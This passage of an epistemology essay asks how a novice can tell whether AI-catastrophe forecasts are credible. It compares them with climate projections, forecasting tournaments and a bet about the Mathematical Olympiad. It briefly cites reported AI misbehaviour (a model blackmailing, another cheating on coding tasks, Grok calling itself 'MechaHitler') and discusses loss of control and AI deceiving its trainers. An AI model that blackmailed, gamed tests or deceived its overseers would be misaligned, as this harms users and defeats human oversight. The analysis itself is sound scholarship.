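Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the warming that followed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69, which roughly means missing the actual warming by 30%. Predicting no change was reasonable in the early 1970s, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades. By the 1990s a novice could have beaten that guess by extending the recent trend, so a good score from that period is less impressive.

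A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate, or because its makers guessed wrong about future emissions. To separate these, the researchers calculated how much warming each model implied for a given amount of forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other human influences impose on the planet. The formula is

implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

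where 3.7 watts per square meter is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming from 1.5 units of forcing, and the world then warms by 0.4°C from 1 unit. The projection was 50% too warm, but both cases imply 1.48°C per doubling, so the model had the climate's response right. By this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The adjustment matters most for a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues. The scenario they called most plausible overstated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. After adjusting for that difference, the projection was about 21% too warm (1.54 ÷ 1.27). Hausfather and colleagues count that as consistent with observations, given the uncertainty in the measurements.

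A novice can check the unadjusted result herself by comparing an old graph with published temperatures, though she has to trust the people who compile them. Five groups compile them, which gives her some protection. To accept the adjusted result, she also has to accept climate scientists' own estimates of forcing. One of the researchers also works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model. The team published its code and data, so a hostile expert could look for mistakes, but most novices couldn't. I would therefore put more weight on the unadjusted count of ten than on the adjusted count of 14 when asking what an outsider can see.

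A correct projection can come partly from luck. Several models from the 1970s overestimated the response to forcing, probably because they left out the time it takes to heat the ocean. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. On RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, a climate scientist who worked on the study concluded that current models are getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". The "mostly" seems fair, and he also said that real uncertainty remains about how sensitive the climate is.

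This record supports projections of average global temperature over a few decades. It is much weaker evidence for projections of rainfall in a particular region or of the economic damage from warming in 2100. Most of the record did not yet exist when Hansen gave his warning in 1988, so climate science was closer to a swamp for someone who heard him then.

### Questions to ask about any domain

The difference between climate science and jazz criticism suggests some questions for a novice to ask before she relies on a domain's experts:

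- Can an ordinary adult recognize any of the domain's successes, or only some of its failures?
- If not, does a field with visible successes rely on this one, and would it fail if this one were wrong?
- Do those successes depend on the part of the domain that the experts are arguing about? Reactors don't settle arguments about quarks, and working AI products may not settle arguments about extinction.
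- If the experts' main claim concerns the distant future, does the same theory make predictions that outsiders can check sooner?
- Will the answers arrive before she has to decide, and can she score them without relying on the people she is judging?

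## Whether a claim of AI catastrophe can ever be scored

A novice who hears that AI will end in catastrophe should ask what exactly the speaker means, because people often run four claims together:

- **Extinction.** AI will kill every human being.
- **Catastrophe with survivors.** AI will kill a huge number of people, or permanently take control away from them, and some will live to see it.
- **Dangerous aims.** AI systems will acquire goals that they would harm people to achieve.
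- **Capability by a date.** AI will be able to do some particular thing by some particular year.

A speaker can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, and it is easy to defend one by arguing for another. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, survey skeptics' arguments, which they reject. One is that AI threatens humanity's existence only if a long series of conditions all hold. They reply that AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. That may be true, but present harm doesn't show that the conditions for extinction will hold. People who dismiss the danger can make a similar mistake when they argue that AI will never want anything, since people could still use it to kill millions.

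The claims also differ in whether they can resolve, which means reaching an outcome that settles them by rules fixed in advance.

| Claim | What would show that it is true | What would show that it is false | Who could see the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by a date | Everyone dies | The date passes and people are alive | Everyone, but only if the claim is false |
| Catastrophe with survivors by a date | Mass deaths, or an obvious loss of control | The date passes without either | Survivors, who may disagree about the cause |
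| Dangerous aims | AI systems repeatedly act on such aims | Nothing that both sides accept | Mostly specialists, who disagree about motives |
| Capability by a date | A test result or a working product | The date passes without one | Most novices, if the rules are clear |

Capability claims usually resolve soonest, but someone has to word them precisely, and making a question easy to score can turn it into one that nobody was worried about. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%, but the question defined matching human intelligence as doing well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor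 agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results don't even show whether an AI can replace a worker.

Survivors of an AI catastrophe would see the deaths but might need experts to explain them. If an engineered virus killed millions of people, for example, most survivors would have to trust investigators to say whether an AI had helped design it. A permanent loss of control is even harder to confirm, because a later generation might regain control no matter how long people had been without it.

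Claims about an AI system's aims are hard to check because people can see what it did but not why. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by current methods will end up with preferences alien to ours. Their online appendix offers six kinds of misbehavior as evidence, including blackmail by one Anthropic model, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that every item on this list is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person.

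Both sides agree about what the systems did, and a novice can read about it. But the two sides didn't agree in advance on what would count as an alien drive, so the list doesn't settle their argument. Whether a drive is alien may also matter less than it seems. One reader of Barnett and colleagues replied that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, since people have selfish preferences.

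### Forecasts that only survivors can score

If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to credit the forecaster. Every past extinction forecast that anyone can check has therefore failed, however high the risk was. People who denied the danger will always look right to survivors, because nobody would be left to see them proved wrong.

Jensen Huang's claim of zero risk by 2030 is an example. If people are alive in 2031, he will have been right, and if they aren't, nobody will be left to point out his mistake. Forecasting contests normally discourage such confidence with the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave zero to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that this is why Metaculus adopted the score. After human extinction, nobody could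 impose that penalty.

This also makes the failure of past doomsday warnings less reassuring than it sounds. In a June 2023 essay published by his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen says that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. Electric lighting didn't ruin society, and people would have noticed if it had, so such examples suggest that people often exaggerate the dangers of new machines. But they can't show how often a technology that could kill everyone would do so, because if one had, nobody would be left to record it.

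Warnings can prevent the disasters they predict, which makes the forecasts false. In the late 1990s programmers rewrote a lot of software that would have misread the year 2000. Little went wrong on January 1, and people still disagree about whether the programmers averted a disaster or there had never been much danger.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor used asteroids to explain the difficulty. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, and they might succeed. The overall probability that an asteroid will kill everyone could therefore be low partly because people would act, so a low probability wouldn't mean that action is unnecessary. With asteroids, one can at least estimate what would happen if nobody did anything. The reader doubted that anyone could do this for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they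 can sell them.

If AI causes no catastrophe, the people who warned of one can say that the precautions worked, and the people who dismissed the warnings can say that there was nothing to prevent. Forecasters could reduce this ambiguity by giving separate probabilities of catastrophe with and without strict precautions. But only one of those conditions will occur, so only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored.

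Many catastrophe claims also depend on systems that nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and events will neither confirm nor refute that claim if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but that the ideas have to work after that point, on the first try.

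Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They say Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and fix problems. As evidence they cite OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became much more controllable as the company found and corrected faults. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to dragons. If you tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how quickly they grew up, because the adults would roast you.

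If Barnett and colleagues are right about the middle stage, novices will see some of the evidence before it is too late. But the two sides also disagree about how much that evidence would show, and more of it can't settle that by itself. If a system behaves well while it is too weak to win a fight, that doesn't show how it would behave if it could win. However, engineers routinely learn from small prototypes, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain why that should fail here. An analogy with dragons doesn't explain it, because there is no actual experience of raising dragons to learn from.

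On the skeptical side, the computer scientist Michael Littman compares work on the safety of future AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him and reply that safety researchers have published a great deal, but publications don't show that the methods will work on systems that don't exist yet. Littman's comparison also applies to reassurance, because someone who doesn't know what a car is can't promise that it will be safe without an airbag.

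### What quiet years can show

Every year without a catastrophe is some evidence against the forecasts of people who expected one. The strength of that evidence depends on the probability they gave and the deadline they set.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.4% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and another gives 10%. The lower figure is close to the median among skilled forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which a forecasting institute ran in 2022. Assume that each forecaster thinks the risk is the same every year from 2026 to 2100, a period of about 74 years. If the total risk is P, the chance of getting through the first n years is

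(1 − P)^(n/74)

The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.9^(10/74), or 98.6%, under the 10% forecast and 99.95% under the 0.4% forecast. The likelihood ratio favors the lower forecast by only 1.014 to 1. A novice who began by thinking the two forecasters equally credible would, after ten such years, be 50.3% confident in the lower forecast.

If she waits until 2100, the ratio rises only to 1.11 to 1, or 99.6% divided by 90%. To reach 20 to 1 at the same yearly rates, she would need about 2,200 years without a catastrophe. A decade without one therefore does little to show which forecaster is better. This is also true of a forecaster who said zero, since the ratio favoring zero over a forecast of 10% by 2100 is the same 1.014 to 1 after ten years.

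Years without catastrophe count more heavily against bolder forecasts with earlier deadlines. A 90% chance of extinction within twenty years, with the same risk each year, implies a risk of about 11% a year, a 32% chance of surviving the first ten years and a 10% chance of surviving all twenty. Survival would therefore favor a forecaster who expected almost no risk by about 3 to 1 after ten years and 10 to 1 after twenty.

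| Forecast of extinction | Yearly risk if constant | Chance of ten quiet years | Chance of quiet until the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% by 2100 | 0.005% | 99.95% | 99.6% |
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 98.6% | 90% |
| 10% within ten years | 1.0% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% within twenty years | 10.9% | 32% | 10% |

The third row is roughly the estimate Hinton told the BBC was not unreasonable. If people are alive and well in 2036, that outcome will favor Jensen Huang's estimate of zero over Hinton's by only 1.11 to 1, which hardly refutes Hinton. The people who risk being proved wrong are those who are sure of doom and name a date.

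The assumption of constant risk is convenient but probably wrong. Most people who fear AI expect the danger to grow as the systems improve. If a forecaster puts nearly all of the 90% into the last five of the twenty years, fifteen years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against the forecast. Such years are also weak evidence about a forecast that applies only after a superintelligence exists.

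A novice can protect herself by asking in advance for the probability of catastrophe in each five-year period, and by keeping the old forecasts. If someone says "90% within twenty years" in 2026 and again in 2036, the ten years without a catastrophe already count 3 to 1 against the first forecast, and the new forecast doesn't change that.

People can learn something from their own survival, even though they couldn't have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, a novice who is alive in 2046 has some reason to doubt a forecaster who gave her a 10% chance of living that long.

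### The charge that the claims are unfalsifiable

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen calls the position of people who fear extinction from AI unscientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know the danger was getting close. He says the usual answer is that he can't prove extinction won't happen.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, set out his argument premise by premise. They used language models to break down the views of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of reasoning, including premises that the speakers left unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation. In the reconstruction, Andreessen argues that:

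1. Arguments for extinction risk make no testable predictions, and claims of that kind are speculation rather than science.
2. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
3. The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.
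4. The arguments are therefore unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence by current methods, everyone will die. This is falsifiable in principle, since they would be wrong if someone built one and people survived. But that test comes too late to be useful, and if they are right, the people who run it will die.

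The third premise is also weak. A chess program finds brilliant moves without evaluating whether chess is worth playing, so a system can be very skilled at reaching a goal and still pursue it blindly. The premise about extraordinary claims is more reasonable, but the two sides disagree about whether the claim is extraordinary. Someone who thinks that people usually lose control of things much smarter than themselves will find survival the more surprising outcome.

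Even if every premise were true, Andreessen's argument would show only that fear of extinction isn't science yet, not that AI is safe. Yet he opens his essay by saying that AI "will not destroy the world".

Barnett and colleagues make a narrower and better objection. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier, weaker systems, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict today's language models, or how easily companies would get those models to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with both.

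Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is not much evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally dismiss the kindness of a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since he might be planning to poison everyone. That comparison is unfair because people have often eaten their colleagues' baking and know that poisoners are rare, whereas nobody has such experience with superintelligent AI.

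A better objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that if bad behavior counts in favor of a theory, its absence has to count against it. Suppose the alien-drives theory gives a 30% chance that a certain test will catch an AI misbehaving, and the rival theory gives 10%. If the test catches something, the odds shift toward the alien-drives theory by a factor of 3. If it doesn't, they shift away by a factor of about 1.3 (90% divided by 70%). Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably hold that good behavior is weak evidence, which is all they claim. But if they count blackmail and cheating as evidence for their theory, they must also count it as slight evidence against the theory each time a system could have misbehaved and didn't.

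Their defenders also reply that the outcome can be easier to predict than the route. *Resources for Part II*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that each detail added to a story about the future makes it less likely. A story with ten steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, has less than a 3% chance of happening exactly as told. But the outcome can still be likely if many routes lead to it.

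An outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves, and climate scientists can say more about average temperatures decades from now than about the weather next month. But people have checked both methods against results. Grandmasters have beaten many beginners, and most of the old climate projections fit the warming that followed. Yudkowsky and Soares need comparable evidence, such as a successful prediction about weaker systems that their opponents would not have made. They also need to show that most routes lead to disaster, which requires considering the routes that don't as well as listing several that do.

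Another reply is that some arguments about AI are logical and need no experiment. A reader of Barnett and colleagues said that the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, and that if he can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a much smarter AI might think of it too. That is a good reason to treat the danger as possible, but it doesn't show that the danger is probable. A valid argument is only as secure as its premises, and premises about a future AI's goals are empirical.

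An unscored claim may still be correct. Goldman's astronomer could have known about an eclipse 130 years in advance, when no novice could check the prediction. A novice who rejected every forecast she couldn't yet test would sometimes reject true ones. Without a score, she lacks one kind of reason to believe the forecaster, but that doesn't give her a reason to think the forecast is false.

Confident dismissals of AI catastrophe are unscored too. Andreessen says that an AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His own questions apply to that claim. What would falsify it, and how would he know that he was wrong? If the answer is an AI that tries to kill everyone, his claim can't be tested before a catastrophe any more than the one he rejects.

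Barnett and colleagues can, however, point to a series of real models that became easier to control, which supports their view of systems up to the present. They are confident that the same process will work on much more powerful systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that it won't, but neither prediction has been scored.

The study of podcast guests suggests why more facts about current systems may not end the argument. Koçak and colleagues looked for the root disagreements in 7,477 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction. Claims about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts 26%. Claims about present or past facts made up only 19%, even though they were 39% of the premises. The exact percentages call for some caution, because language models did the sorting and podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. But the pattern fits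 the exchange over "MechaHitler", where everyone agreed about what had happened.

Koçak and colleagues found three root disagreements between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became irreversible, and whether the usual history of countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance. Koçak and colleagues call all three questions researchable. Outsiders may be able to watch how gradually capabilities grow, but it is much less clear what research could show in advance that people would recover from a kind of disaster that has never happened.

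### Where the probabilities come from

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has justified any of the probabilities of extinction from AI that people cite in policy debates, though they don't say that nobody should assign a probability to a unique event. They point out that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would accept the number without asking for evidence. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability.

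The first way to estimate a risk is induction from similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk from AI in the same way, using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

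The second is deduction from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe, although no human has ever seen that happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and worked out how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated when machines will match the human brain by counting its computations, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much shakier, and the estimates do not cover whether people would lose control.

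The asteroid case also answers Andreessen well, because it shows that a probability can be well grounded without a track record on the event itself. Nobody has scored a forecast of extinction by asteroid, but the probabilities are credible because astronomers tested the parts of the theory separately. The estimates for AI have neither a track record nor a tested theory.

That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still ask people to trust it because she has been right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at calling elections would not make anyone believe a forecast of an alien landing, and that errors about rare events barely affect ordinary scores.

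Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks. They demonstrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports anything below 1% as 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. An organizer would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would come out ahead under the logarithmic score. With a squared-error score, like the one in Alice Huang's simulation, he would need about a trillion.

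That conclusion is too strong, because the number of questions needed depends on which questions are asked. In the example, only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so nearly all the questions are useless for finding the fault. An organizer who suspected the fault could choose only very unlikely events. If the second forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events, she would expect about three to happen. Almost certainly none would, and her forecasts imply only about a 5% chance of that. The result would therefore favor the true probabilities over hers by about 20 to 1.

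Forecasts of AI extinction are hard to score because there aren't 300 similar events to ask forecasters about. A forecaster might estimate the risk of floods and plane crashes very well and still be wildly wrong about AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection, that the event resembles nothing else, is therefore the one that matters. It applies to forecasters who underestimate the risk as much as to those who overestimate it.

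Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates are probably too high. AI researchers tend to enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and in the insular AI safety community a high estimate can signal commitment. They add that the logarithmic score gives uncertain forecasters a reason to report the higher end of their range, since it heavily penalizes a forecast of zero. This last argument is less convincing, because if someone thinks it equally likely that the risk is 2% or practically nothing, her probability is 1%, and reporting it isn't exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but set them aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. A novice who only wants to know what to believe has to consider those reasons too.

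Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median among skilled forecasters. The optimistic end of one group and the pessimistic end of the other differed by a factor of at least 100. Averaging these estimates helps only if their errors are independent, and people who share assumptions may all be wrong in the same direction.

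Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities is useful even for events like these and can help with policy. Numbers are at least clearer than words. A listener can't tell how far apart "a meaningful risk" and "very unlikely" are, but can see that 3% is about eight times 0.38%. This makes the experts' opinions easier to compare, but not more reliable.

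Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on policy. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their essay in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy would raise it.

Their best defense is that the burden of proof falls first on the people who want restrictions. They argue that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probability estimates. Reasonable people can accept this principle about when governments may act, but it gives a novice no reason to think that the probability of catastrophe is low.

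## Whether accurate forecasts of AI progress show whom to trust on catastrophe

Nobody can yet score a forecast about whether AI will kill everyone, but forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked regularly. For example, a novice can look up in January whether someone correctly predicted the best score that any system would reach on a test by the end of the previous year. If accuracy on such questions showed whom to trust about catastrophe, it would help novices recognize experts, as a working reactor does for particle physics. These are proxy questions, meaning that they resolve soon and people offer them as evidence about a claim that doesn't.

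A correct answer to a proxy question supports a forecaster's catastrophe claim only if the same reasoning produced both. The astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631, and it did. Kepler also cast horoscopes, but his success with Mercury doesn't support them, because he calculated the crossing from laws of planetary motion, which don't predict events in people's lives. The forecaster's rivals must also have expected something different. If Hinton and LeCun both predict that chatbots will improve, the improvement can't help anyone choose between them.

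Most forecasts of AI catastrophe combine the probability that people will build extremely capable AI with the probability that such an AI would cause a catastrophe. A forecaster who puts these at 40% and 1% has an overall estimate of 0.4%. If surprising test results convince her that extremely capable AI is certain, her estimate rises only to 1%, because test results are little evidence about whether such an AI would cause a catastrophe. If the same results convince a forecaster who starts with 40% and 50%, his estimate rises from 20% to 50%, so the two still differ by a factor of fifty.

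### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Roughly half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Participants answered 172 questions, some resolving in 2024 and others not until 2100.

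*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Later they merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members of each merged team argued with one another and submitted their forecasts again.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with median estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction.

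Months of argument barely changed participants' minds, although the organizers paid for persuasive reasoning. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when any embarrassment would come further in the future. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

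The medians don't show what experts in general believe. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. A reader of the Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some participants also complained of careless answers, and one recalled a forecaster who expected fewer than 100 more people ever to be born.

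The wording of the questions may also affect the estimates. When the Institute surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another, which used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An Institute employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to such changes in wording, but the Institute hadn't tested them.

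The organizers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so on long-run questions they rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. That may be a slight reason to prefer the lower estimates, but the scores mostly measure knowledge of other people's opinions. Someone whose own estimate happens to be typical can do well by assuming that everyone else agrees.

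### The first questions resolve

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, including four on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
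| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. They probably weren't, because the same advances in language models may have raised all the scores. If so, the experts were right about one advance rather than four, and odds of 3 or 4 to 1 are more reasonable.

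Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappears, and superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more.

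On both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They were closer to the truth on AI, where progress was fast, and further from it on climate technology, where progress was slow. The two groups of specialists were mostly different people, but the comparison should still worry a novice. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or they may just have been enthusiastic about a technology that happened to do well. Four results are too few to tell which explanation is right.

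The Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast 2024 well were about as likely to give a high estimate of extinction risk as people who had forecast it badly.

With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could have missed a weak link. The test had only 38 questions, and luck in the scores would push the measured correlation toward zero. The accuracy score also covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't isolate skill at forecasting AI. Many questions were easy because they asked about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended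 the trend.

Opponents also often expected the same short-run results, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Avital Morris, writing with the Institute's staff, explained that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were meant to predict. If people who fear extinction and people who don't expect the same result in 2030, that result won't show who is right about 2100. The organizers knew before the tournament that this might happen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had described the field as one of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies".

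The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so the groups disagree on this one. But a novice who scores them by Bostrom's opinion is relying on someone well known for warning about superintelligence, whose views on AI danger are in dispute.

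### People who expected slower progress

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI should count against their low estimate of extinction risk to the extent that they based it on an expectation that AI would stall. Some of them apparently reasoned this way. One superforecaster who took part recalled that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

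The organizers asked superforecasters to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, assuming that something like AGI would arrive by 2070. Their estimate was about 1%, more than four times what they gave without that assumption. A superforecaster who now thinks AGI is coming soon therefore has reason to raise her estimate to something like 1%. To reach the 10% that Hinton called not unreasonable, she would also have to change her mind about how dangerous AGI would be, and the four results in the table aren't evidence about that.

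Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent test results suggest the median expert's forecasts are substantially too low. People who have relied on AI slowing down have a poor recent record, so a novice should discount any reassurance that depends on a slowdown.

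Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because he doesn't think the tests measure what matters. Its example is Ege Erdil, one of the critics who called stories of doom unfalsifiable. High test scores are not evidence against skeptics like him, who predicted them.

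Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had found the survey through the website AI Digest, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

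These worried forecasters predicted AI test scores well. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They forecast 62% on a cybersecurity test, where the best score was 82%, and 88% on a coding test, where the best score was 80.9%. Their forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

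Most of the forecasters feared AI, so a novice can't tell from their accuracy how well people without that fear would have done. In the survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly lower than people who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to find something measurable that they disagreed about. Both take the danger from AI seriously, but Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic and expects a more sudden change. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this an 8%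 chance and recorded Yudkowsky's probability as at least 16%, which he later treated as exactly 16%.

Christiano calculated in advance how much each result should shift the odds between his view and Yudkowsky's. If an AI won gold, the odds would shift toward Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, because he considered that outcome twice as likely as Christiano did. If no AI won gold, the odds would shift toward Christiano by a factor of 92% divided by 84%, or about 1.1.

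AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The terms of the bet were somewhat unclear, because both men had also mentioned the end of 2025 in their early discussion. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market's page, quotes Christiano as wanting to settle the bet by whether the AI had existed before the contest. A reader of his post later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

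Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought gold was unlikely. His 16% was closer than the superforecasters' 2.3%, while Christiano's 8% was about the same as the tournament experts' 8.6%. One reader of the post had given 30% and so, by the same arithmetic, did nearly twice as well as Yudkowsky, but nobody takes this as a reason to adopt that reader's opinions about extinction.

Yudkowsky's win gives a little support to one premise of his pessimism, that AI abilities could jump very rapidly. Such a jump, called a hard takeoff, would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Christiano had said that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The win doesn't support the premise that a superintelligence would have goals hostile to people.

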